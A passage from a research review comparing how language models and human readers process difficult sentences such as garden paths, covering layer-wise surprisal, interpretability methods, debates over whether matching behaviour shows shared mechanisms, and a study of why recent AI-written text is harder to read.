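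Written reasoning gives a left-to-right model some of a bidirectional model's ability to interpret a word using the words that follow it. If the model writes "the deer ran, so the man hunted something else", it produces a second "deer", whose state can take the whole original sentence into account. A question that repeats "deer" can have the same effect. Each new token also goes through all the layers, so the model can build on a conclusion it has already written. This could explain why reasoning helped GPT-5 so much on garden paths. Researchers could test this by altering the part of the written reasoning that states the sentence's structure and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

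### Layers as a time course

Some researchers look for a parallel to human processing time in the sequence of a model's layers. The usual method, called the logit lens, takes the state at an intermediate layer and sends it directly to the model's output step, which gives a probability for each possible next token as if the model had stopped there. Researchers can then calculate surprisal at every layer.

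Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of human responses, averaged over models. Higher is better, and the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
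| Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Stories, Maze task | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| Separate sentences, self-paced reading | 7.4 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| Separate sentences, first-pass gaze | 8.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Separate sentences, Maze task | 4.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |

Early layers generally fitted self-paced reading and first-pass gaze best, while later layers best fitted the Maze task and usually the N400. The separate sentences were an exception, perhaps because they are more complex. When each model's best layer was used, larger models mostly fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. The poor fit that Oh and Schuler found for large models may therefore be a problem with those models' last layers.

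Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers closely resembles surprisal from a model that uses only pairs of adjacent words. They suggest that people in these tasks also make limited use of context. But, as with the shortened contexts in an earlier section, the fit may improve simply because word-pair statistics affect reading times. The better fit therefore doesn't show that early layers correspond to an early stage of human reading.

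Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, compared two measures from the same eye-tracking records of people reading English as a second language. The layers that best predicted total time on a word, which includes later visits, were slightly deeper than those that best predicted first-pass time. The difference averaged only 5% of the model's depth for readers with large vocabularies and 3% for those with small ones. Hayakawa and Saggion warn against matching layers to stages of human thought, and *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that the probabilities of likely next words fluctuate wildly from layer to layer, in patterns that differ between models.

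The evidence is weakest for the measures most relevant to reanalysis. Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm the early-to-late pattern for second-pass gaze or for the P600. For syntactically difficult sentences, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) found that later layers estimated human effort better than earlier ones but still underestimated it. Timkey and colleagues also thought that surprisal from internal layers was unlikely to explain rereading. A model applies the same number of layers to every word, so nothing in this sequence of layers corresponds to a reader failing on one word and going back to another.

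Comparing layers can also show whether a model switches from one answer to another. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked models questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the capital of Illinois, where Chicago competes with the correct answer, Springfield. At each layer, they subtracted the log probability of the tempting answer from that of the correct one. If the difference is −3 in a middle layer and +2 at the end, the model first favored Chicago and then switched to Springfield. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed this pattern on such questions, while GPT-2 favored the wrong answer throughout and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the right one.

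Measures of how the probabilities changed across layers helped to predict human accuracy and response times beyond what the final layer predicted. None of the tasks involved garden paths or reading times, but the method would suit comprehension questions. A model that favors "yes, the man hunted the deer" in its middle layers and "no" in its final layer would have overcome the misreading while answering, without changing any of its internal states for the original sentence.

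### From two units to human errors

The best example of a mechanism that led to a prediction about people comes from recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied networks of this kind that were trained only to predict the next word. They disabled the units one at a time and tested whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. In the 1,300-unit English network they described in 2019, only two units kept track of the subject's number across a long gap, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Other units also tracked number, but the most recent noun overwrote what they had stored.

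With this mechanism, the network should make more errors on the inner verb of a nested sentence than on the outer one, although the outer verb is farther from its subject. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the long-range units store the plural "keys" until "are", leaving only the short-range units to store the singular "man". The plural "cabinets" then overwrites that singular, so the network should assign a higher probability to "hold" than to "holds".

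In 2021, Lakretz and colleagues tested this on a network trained on Italian and on Italian speakers, who had to detect agreement errors in nested sentences. The two showed similar patterns of errors, and both had particular trouble with the inner verb when other words separated it from its subject. But people still did better than chance on those verbs, while the network did worse than chance, systematically choosing the wrong form. Human memory may share the network's difficulty with inner dependencies, but people must have some other way to keep track of the inner subject.

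Transformers don't have to keep a subject's number in a few units, because they can access the subject directly. Yet without practice, the transformers in Lakretz and colleagues' 2022 study also failed on long inner links, so the same error can evidently arise in a network with a very different kind of memory. Researchers have since used sparse features to trace subject–verb agreement in transformers, but Hanna and Mueller report that the resulting descriptions were about as incomplete as their own description of how Pythia processes NP/S sentences. None of the transformer studies described here used a mechanism to predict a new human error and then tested whether people make it.

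The rule a transformer learns can also depend on how many nested sentences it was trained on. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't" instead. The training questions were consistent with both rules. Some models were also trained to copy statements, and the researchers varied whether those statements contained center embeddings.

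Every model did perfectly on new questions of the kind it had trained on. None of the 50 training runs learned the correct rule without center-embedded statements. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored the correct rule. On a second task, choosing verb forms, most runs learned the correct rule once center-embedded sentences made up half of the training examples. With a mixture of sentence types, runs that differed only in their random starting point could end up with opposite rules, and other runs kept switching between the two.

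These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, so the proportions are weak evidence about English. But they show why a mechanism found in one trained model may be absent from another, even if both give the same answers on ordinary sentences.

### What would count as reanalysis

A model has to link "the deer" to "ran" even when there is a comma after "hunted", so making that link doesn't necessarily mean it has revised anything. Reanalysis would have to involve computation at or after "ran" that the model needs for the garden-path sentence but not for the version with the comma. Disabling that computation should make the model continue or answer as if the man had hunted the deer, while leaving its handling of the comma version largely intact.

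Even this could be a shift between two readings that were both active from the start, as surprisal theory proposes. To rule that out, researchers could switch off the features for the correct reading before the critical word and leave the model free to compute them afterwards. Timkey and Linzen did something similar when they removed every tree compatible with the correct reading from their networks, which then could not recover it. If a transformer still arrived at the correct structure after reading "ran", and its later answers depended on the newly computed features, that would be good evidence of reanalysis. The test would need a fuller list of features than Hanna and Mueller's, because any missed feature could keep the correct reading active.

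## What shared difficulty shows about structure, and its use in interpretability

If a model finds a garden path hard and its control easy, as people do, that doesn't show that it works out sentence structure as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this kind of inference makes a logical mistake called affirming the consequent. If a model works as people do, its results should match theirs, but matching results don't prove that it works as people do, just as wet grass doesn't prove that it rained. Guest and Martin discuss neural networks as models of the brain, with most of their examples from vision, but the argument applies equally to reading.

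Their example is two clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but taking one apart doesn't show how the other works.

Guest and Martin also complain that researchers treat successes and failures differently. Tiny changes to the pixels of a panda photograph can make an image-recognition network answer "gibbon", even though the picture is still obviously a panda to people. Researchers usually conclude that the network needs different training, and rarely that its earlier agreement with people meant less than they had thought.

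"As people do" is also ambiguous. A model might represent the same relations between words that a reader does, such as "the lamb" being the subject of "remained", but reach them by different steps. Showing that a model represents these relations is much easier than showing that it makes the same false start and then repairs it.

### How far a match should shift the odds

A match can't prove that a model works as people do, but it can make this more likely. How much more depends on how often a system that works differently would produce the same match:

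$$\frac{P(\text{human-like} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{unlike} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{human-like})}{P(\text{unlike})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{human-like})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unlike})}$$

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If a human-like system and an unlike one would both produce a result 95% of the time, the ratio is 1, and the result is not evidence either way. If the human-like system would produce it 60% of the time and the unlike one 10%, the ratio is 6. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model is human-like, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 6 to 4, which is 60%.

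Failing a test is also evidence. In the second case, a human-like system would fail 40% of the time and a system unlike humans 90% of the time, a ratio of 0.44. A failure should therefore lower the probability that the system is human-like from 20% to 10%. This answers Guest and Martin's complaint, because a researcher who accepts the first change has to accept the second.

It is difficult to estimate how often a system unlike a person would pass a test, because doing so requires describing a particular system. Slaats and Martin (2025) built one in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*. They trained one recurrent network on sentences from a toy grammar with 27 words, and another on the same sentences with the words within each sentence scrambled. Scrambling keeps the frequency of every word but removes the sentence structure. On new, unscrambled sentences, the surprisal values from the two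 networks had a correlation of 0.92. When they repeated the comparison with 700,000 words of English film subtitles, the correlation was 0.91.

If reading times follow one of these sets of surprisal values, they will probably follow the other fairly well. A good fit over all the words of a text is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of sentence structure. The study of main verbs supports this, since its five-token models matched the transformers over all words but failed at the verb.

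Most of the agreement between the network trained on normal sentences and the one trained on scrambled sentences comes from word frequency, which is the same for the critical word of a garden path and its control. The network trained on scrambled sentences has learned nothing about word order, so it should assign "remained" about the same probability in "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" as in the version with a comma after "attacked". The garden-path comparison can therefore rule out the possibility that a network matches human difficulty without having learned word order, which a good fit to ordinary text can't do.

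### Which matches are hard to produce by other means

The table ranks kinds of match from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The order is a judgment, because nobody has measured how often a wide range of different systems would produce each kind.

| Kind of match | Example | How an unlike system could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | The critical word is more surprising than in the control | Learning that a comma usually comes before such a verb |
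| Ordering | NP/S is easiest and MV/RR hardest | Finding rare constructions harder, or luck if there are only a few |
| Size | A predicted slowdown of 150 ms where people slow down by 150 ms | Extra training on human reading times |
| Location | In an object relative, difficulty at both "the kids" and "followed" | Reacting to unusual words that happen to be where people slow down |
| Type of error | Knowing that the lamb remained calm but also believing that the girl attacked it | Guessing from what usually happens |
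| Response to intervention | The difficulty shrinks in people and in the model after the same change | Depending on the same things as people for every change tried |

The value of a match in size depends on how the researcher chose the model. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Ryan Cotterell proves that for practically any pattern of difficulty, some language model has surprisal values that fit it. Suppose only two words can come next, and readers take 12 ms longer on one than on the other. At 4 ms per bit, the slower word needs 3 more bits of surprisal, so it has to be one-eighth as likely. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9 fits the delay exactly. The same method works for any number of words and any delays, as long as each context can have its own baseline reading time.

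Finding a model that fits human difficulty shows nothing by itself. The fit becomes informative if the researcher chose the model for other reasons, or if it also has to explain something new. For example, models with extra training on garden paths match human slowdowns on new garden paths, but according to Cotterell they still don't reproduce the greater difficulty of object relatives compared with subject relatives. The extra training may have given them the right size of effect for one kind of sentence without giving them whatever makes sentences hard for people in general. But on the memory view, the two difficulties have different causes, so success on one shouldn't carry over to the other.

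The location of a delay is harder to match by adjusting a model afterwards than its size. Changing the conversion rate makes every predicted delay larger or smaller, but it can't move a delay from the noun to the verb. For garden paths, however, location is weak evidence, because any system that reads from left to right and has learned some grammar should react at the first word that rules out the usual reading. Object relatives are a better test because people have trouble at two words, apparently for different reasons.

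Many studies of ordinary text hardly test where difficulty occurs. *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, by Andrés Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, points to a mistake in the Natural Stories corpus, a collection of self-paced reading times that more than 120 papers had cited. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the reading times in the original release were misaligned with the words by one position, and they advised researchers to rerun their analyses. Shain and colleagues had used the corpus, as had Oh and Schuler. Surprisal had fitted the misaligned times well enough that nobody became suspicious.

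Many analyses also use the surprisal of earlier words to account for spillover, so shifting the reading times by one word needn't ruin the fit. But a method that gives good results even when reading times are matched to the wrong words can't show that a model has difficulty at the same words people do.

Errors are more informative if they are selective. A system that fails to parse a garden path should do badly on every question about it. Many people instead get the end of the sentence right while keeping part of the misreading, and some models do the same. Even then, a researcher has to rule out guessing from plausibility, which clearly explains part of the models' trouble with the nested sentences in CenterBench.

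Interventions come last in the table because each one is another test that could reveal differences between people and a system that works differently. Many interventions can be changes to the sentence, so researchers can try them on both people and models. For example, replacing "attacked" with "struggled", which can't take an object, should make the sentence easier for any reader, human or model, that uses knowledge of verbs, but not for a system whose difficulty comes only from the missing comma.

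### Shared structure or shortcuts

Some researchers see agreement with people as evidence of shared structure. Guest and Martin quote a 2004 paper that concluded from a close match that a network's representations and processes "may provide a good analog" to those of people. For language, a better argument starts with the source of the statistics. *Lexical Surprisal Shapes the Time Course of Syntactic Structure Building* cites early modeling work that found the statistical patterns of language to be a direct consequence of its syntax. It also cites evidence that large networks can capture patterns associated with hierarchical structure. To predict text well, a network probably has to learn something that corresponds to this structure, in whatever form.

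The garden-path results support this up to a point. Nobody programmed the early recurrent networks to treat "scratched" and "struggled" differently, but the two with the most training did. This doesn't show that models and people share a mechanism, though, because people avoid writing constructions that they find hard. A model could assign those constructions low probability just because they are rare, without sharing the process that makes them hard for people.

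Others see the disagreements as evidence that models use shortcuts, such as word frequency, familiar word combinations and common sense. Slaats and Martin, for example, calculated surprisal for Dutch with a model that uses only the two preceding words.

| Dutch sentence, in translation | Surprisal of the noun |
| --- | --- |
| A man was lying in the street. | 7.1 bits |
| A men was lying in the street. | 14.9 bits |
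| A goldfish was lying in the street. | 15.4 bits |
| A goldfishes was lying in the street. | 21.9 bits |

The goldfish sentence is grammatical and easy to understand, yet its noun has about the same surprisal as "men" in the ungrammatical "A men". Slaats and Martin conclude that probability and grammaticality are different.

They are right about the raw values, but the model did detect the error. Compared with each sentence's own control, the wrong plural adds 7.8 bits for the man and 6.5 for the goldfish. More worryingly, the model detected the error with a memory of two words and no sentence structure. A model can pass a well-controlled grammar test by a shortcut if the words that decide the answer are close together. In the lamb sentence, only "the lamb" separates "attacked" from "remained", so researchers should also test versions with a longer phrase between them.

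The shortcut argument also has a weakness, because people take shortcuts too. In Christianson and colleagues' study, readers misunderstood far fewer garden-path sentences when the misreading was implausible, so a model swayed by plausibility isn't necessarily unlike a person. An error supports the shortcut view only if people would not make it under the same conditions.

### Whether behavior can decide

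A third group doubts that comparing behavior can settle the matter at all. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues tried to show the problem of the two clocks in real models. They took the smallest GPT-2, a Pythia model of similar size, and RoBERTa, and compared their predictions with words that people had supplied to complete about 3,000 sentences. GPT-2's and Pythia's probabilities were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.92. (The best correlation with people was much lower, at 0.45, and agreement was worst for the words that few people chose.)

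To see how each model arrived at its prediction, they then applied the logit lens to 2,398 other sentence openings, found the ten most likely next tokens at every layer, and counted how many were English words. Almost none of Pythia's early guesses were words, and many were strings of brackets and punctuation. The share of words then rose quickly and leveled off around layer 10 of 13. GPT-2's guesses were mostly common words such as "the" and "a" from the start. RoBERTa's guesses started as words, stopped being words in the middle layers, and were words again at the end.

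Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that surprisal values from different models are not interchangeable, even if they fit human data equally well, because each model computes them differently. They want researchers to say in advance which features of a model they think people could plausibly share, and why.

The experiment is weaker than the argument. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to turn words into internal states and to turn its final states back into words, while Pythia uses two separate tables. The lens will therefore turn an early state that still mostly represents the current word into a word in GPT-2, but may turn it into nonsense in Pythia. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference. If so, they partly measured how well the lens works on each model, and the two models could still handle grammar in similar ways.

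Cotterell objects more broadly that any test of a theory about what people compute has to use some particular model, so if the choice of model spoils the test, no such theory can be tested. He also says the paper doesn't define what makes a transformer a "black box" when a probabilistic grammar isn't one. His own remedy is similar in practice, though. He wants to base the model on independent facts about readers, such as their memory limits.

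Slaats and Martin have a different objection to surprisal as an explanation. They argue that predicting a word is not the same as understanding it. A visitor to a foreign country who passes the same three-word sign every day will soon be able to predict the third word from the first two without knowing what the sign means. Probability still has a role in their proposal, where an unexpected word is a cue that a new phrase may be starting, but some other process builds the phrase. An account of comprehension would have to describe that process, and surprisal doesn't, even when it fits the data well.

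The clock example is convincing only if nobody disturbs the clocks. A clockwork clock stops if its owner forgets to wind it, and a digital one stops when its battery is removed, so anyone who can interfere with them can tell which is which without opening either. People and models are also far from behaving identically, so researchers don't yet face the problem of different mechanisms producing identical behavior. Guest and Martin do allow researchers to reason from a match to its best explanation, provided they have good explanations to choose from and state what the comparison assumes.

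### Why a mismatch doesn't mean that structure is missing

The same caution applies when a model fails to match human difficulty, because it may handle structure better than people do. GPT-5 did far better than people on questions about double center embeddings, which doesn't suggest that it lacked the structure. Miller and Chomsky's person with pencil and paper would also fail a test that looked for the mistakes people make when doing sums in their heads.

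Surprisal can also hide what a model represents, because two models with different analyses of a sentence can give the next word the same probability. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* makes this point, citing Li and colleagues' probes as evidence that internal states sometimes reflect a change of structure. It argues that surprisal mixes such changes with everything else that affects a word's probability. On that account, when the predicted slowdown is far smaller than the human one, the gap is due more to the measure than to the model's grammar.

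Testing a model with questions can also understate what it knows. A small model may fail because it can't do the task, and an answer scored as wrong about whether the man hunted the deer may be a sensible inference.

Finally, people slow down partly because they reread, and a transformer can't take longer over a hard word unless it writes out its reasoning. The gap in rereading time is good evidence that the model doesn't go through the human process, but it is little evidence about whether the model knows that the lamb is the subject of "remained", because the model wouldn't reread either way.

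### Using a garden path to look inside a model

Interpretability researchers can still use human difficulty to decide where to look. A garden path is a short sentence in which one word overturns one grammatical relation, and decades of experiments have identified that word. The procedure below uses the NP/Z sentence about the girl and the lamb, with invented numbers to show what each step would measure.

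If the only control is the same sentence with a comma, it is impossible to tell whether the difficulty comes from the garden path or from the missing comma. Adding a control that also lacks the comma but uses an intransitive verb, such as "struggled", separates the two.

| | No comma | Comma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm. | 13 bits | 7 bits |
| When the girl struggled the lamb remained relatively calm. | 9 bits | 7 bits |

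Leaving out the comma after "attacked" raises the surprisal of "remained" by 6 bits, but leaving it out after "struggled" raises it by only 2. The extra 4 bits need explaining because they appear only when "the lamb" could be the verb's object.

To find the word where behavior changes, the researcher compares surprisal at every word, since the models might already differ at "the lamb", and then asks them whether the girl attacked the lamb. If the answer is wrong only in the garden-path version, the misreading has lasted beyond the critical word. If only surprisal changes, there may be only a momentary expectation to explain.

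One way to locate the cause is to run the model on both sentences without a comma and copy the internal state for "lamb" from the "struggled" sentence into the "attacked" one, one layer at a time. If copying it at layer 6 lowers the surprisal of "remained" from 13 bits to 10, that state accounts for 3 of the 4 bits. The researcher can then look for the sparse features that differ between the two states, such as one that is active on grammatical objects.

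If the object feature at "lamb" is the cause, switching off that feature alone should make "remained" less surprising and the wrong answer less likely, while barely changing the results for the comma version. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features should not make "remained" less surprising or the wrong answer less likely. Hanna and Mueller's experiments on Pythia tested much of this for the model's predictions, but not for its answers.

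A feature found in one pair of sentences may simply respond to lambs, so the researcher should find it with some sentences and test it on others, including some with a longer phrase between the verbs. The most obvious rival explanation is that the feature only signals a missing comma. "When the girl attacked the lamb the ewe remained relatively calm" can distinguish the two explanations, because it also lacks a comma but the girl did attack the lamb. If the feature represents the object, switching it off should make the model deny the attack when asked about it. If the feature only signals a missing comma, the model's answer shouldn't change. The NP/S sentence "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" is also a useful test because it doesn't need a comma.

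Success at all five steps would explain how this model handles this kind of sentence, but linking the mechanism to people requires more evidence. Some NP/Z sentences slow readers far more than others, and the reasons are still mostly unknown. If the feature is strongest in the sentences that people find hardest, even after allowing for plausibility and verb frequency, it might represent something that readers also depend on. The best test would be predicting a human error that nobody has looked for, as Lakretz and colleagues did in 2021 with agreement errors in nested sentences.

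### Where human difficulty is a poor guide

The procedure works only with sentences that are hard for the model. If GPT-5 handles double center embeddings easily, a researcher who looks inside it for the source of the confusion will find nothing, or will mistake something harmless for it. Such sentences are still worth studying to see how the model correctly matches three subjects with three verbs, but researchers can't learn that from human errors.

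Research that starts from human difficulty also never tests sentences that people find easy and models find hard. The altered panda is the classic example from vision, and testing only pictures that are hard for people, such as blurred or crowded ones, would not have revealed it. Language models can have such weaknesses too, since Lakretz and colleagues' network did worse than chance on some verbs where people did better than chance. To find these weaknesses, researchers have to start from the model's own errors or test large numbers of automatically generated sentences.

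Nusbaumer and colleagues blame working memory for the delay at "leaves" in "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves", which their models hardly predicted. That explanation could mislead an interpretability researcher into looking for a fading memory of "violinist" in a transformer, which can look the word up directly. If a transformer does have trouble at "leaves", a better first guess is that "conductor" is competing with "violinist" for attention. That would resemble the difficulty people have with similar nouns, but it wouldn't involve forgetting.

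A finding from one model may also not hold for another. Qin and colleagues found that models trained on the same examples in separate runs sometimes learned opposite rules, so researchers need to check a mechanism in several models before comparing it with people.

### When models write the hard sentences

It also matters how hard model-written text is for people, since they now read a great deal of it. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested the common complaint that this text has become harder to follow. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and some text from five smaller open models. They counted features that earlier research had linked to difficulty.

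| Feature | Example from a model | Possible trouble for readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object relative without "that" | "the job you hate" | No warning that a clause is starting |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Unclear which noun goes with which |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The word first looks like a noun |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | The subject doesn't suit the verb |

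They also measured the distance between linked words and the number of word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection.

All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects with such verbs than people did in comparable texts. They also used rare word sequences more often, though Clark and colleagues could compare these with human writing only for the essays. In conversation, most of the nine also had longer distances between linked words, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that". The human texts weren't perfect matches. Those used for conversation were film subtitles, which scriptwriters keep short and simple.

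A second comparison avoids that problem. Clark and colleagues used a translation program to translate every sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a feature becomes rarer, the model used it when it could have said the same thing another way. Rare word pairs, inanimate subjects, nouns used as verbs and object relatives without "that" mostly became rarer. Object relatives with "that" became more common, so the models prefer to leave out the optional "that" but don't prefer object relatives in general.

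Translation programs favor common wording, so some of these changes would happen to any text. But text from the small Llama models changed much less, which suggests that the recent models do write differently. In the open Olmo family, the changes were smallest for the model trained only to predict text, larger for the one trained to follow instructions, and largest for the one trained to reason.

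Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code. An answer can be correct even if nobody understands the wording, and shorter text leaves more room in the model's context window. They couldn't observe how companies train their models, so they tested the idea on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, rewarding accuracy and penalizing length. Most of the events had two correct wordings, one shorter than the other.

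The length penalty made the model favor the shorter wording, and a larger penalty strengthened this preference. Without a second penalty for drifting from its original word choices, the model left out the optional "that" in over 98% of cases, even at the lowest length penalty. It also began to leave out "that" in constructions it hadn't practiced, such as "sure that". But only one of four unrelated pairs of constructions shifted, and only without the second penalty. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't explain the lifeless subjects or the stacked nouns.

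This study bears on garden paths because "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation" differs from its control only in leaving out "that". People include the word more often when what follows is hard to predict, which is when readers most need it. A model that always leaves it out will sometimes produce an NP/S garden path.

Clark and colleagues measured texts and tested no readers, so how much this matters to readers is still unknown. Some of their counts probably overstate the difficulty. Most of the object relatives they print have pronouns as subjects, as in "the job you hate", and Reali and Christiansen found that people read this kind faster than the matching subject relatives. Leaving out a word also saves the time it takes to read. The average NP/S slowdown is much less than the time people usually spend on a word in self-paced reading, so the shorter sentence may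 even be quicker to read. Misunderstanding is a greater danger than slower reading, because readers of MV/RR sentences, which leave out words like "who was", often still have the wrong interpretation when they finish.

People who check code, reports or a model's written reasoning need to understand such sentences, and another model may not reliably predict whether they will. GPT-5 had almost no trouble with nested sentences that defeated most people, and surprisal predicts only a small part of the delay that garden-path sentences cause. An automatic check based on either could pass a text that people misread. Counting the difficult constructions directly is safer, and many are easy to repair by restoring a "that" or a comma, or by splitting up a stack of nouns. The problem also varies between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used the difficult features less than its predecessor, Opus 5,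 on 19 of 21 comparisons. Nobody has reported an experiment on whether people find its text easier. A simple one would give some readers the original sentences and others the repaired ones, then compare their reading times and answers.
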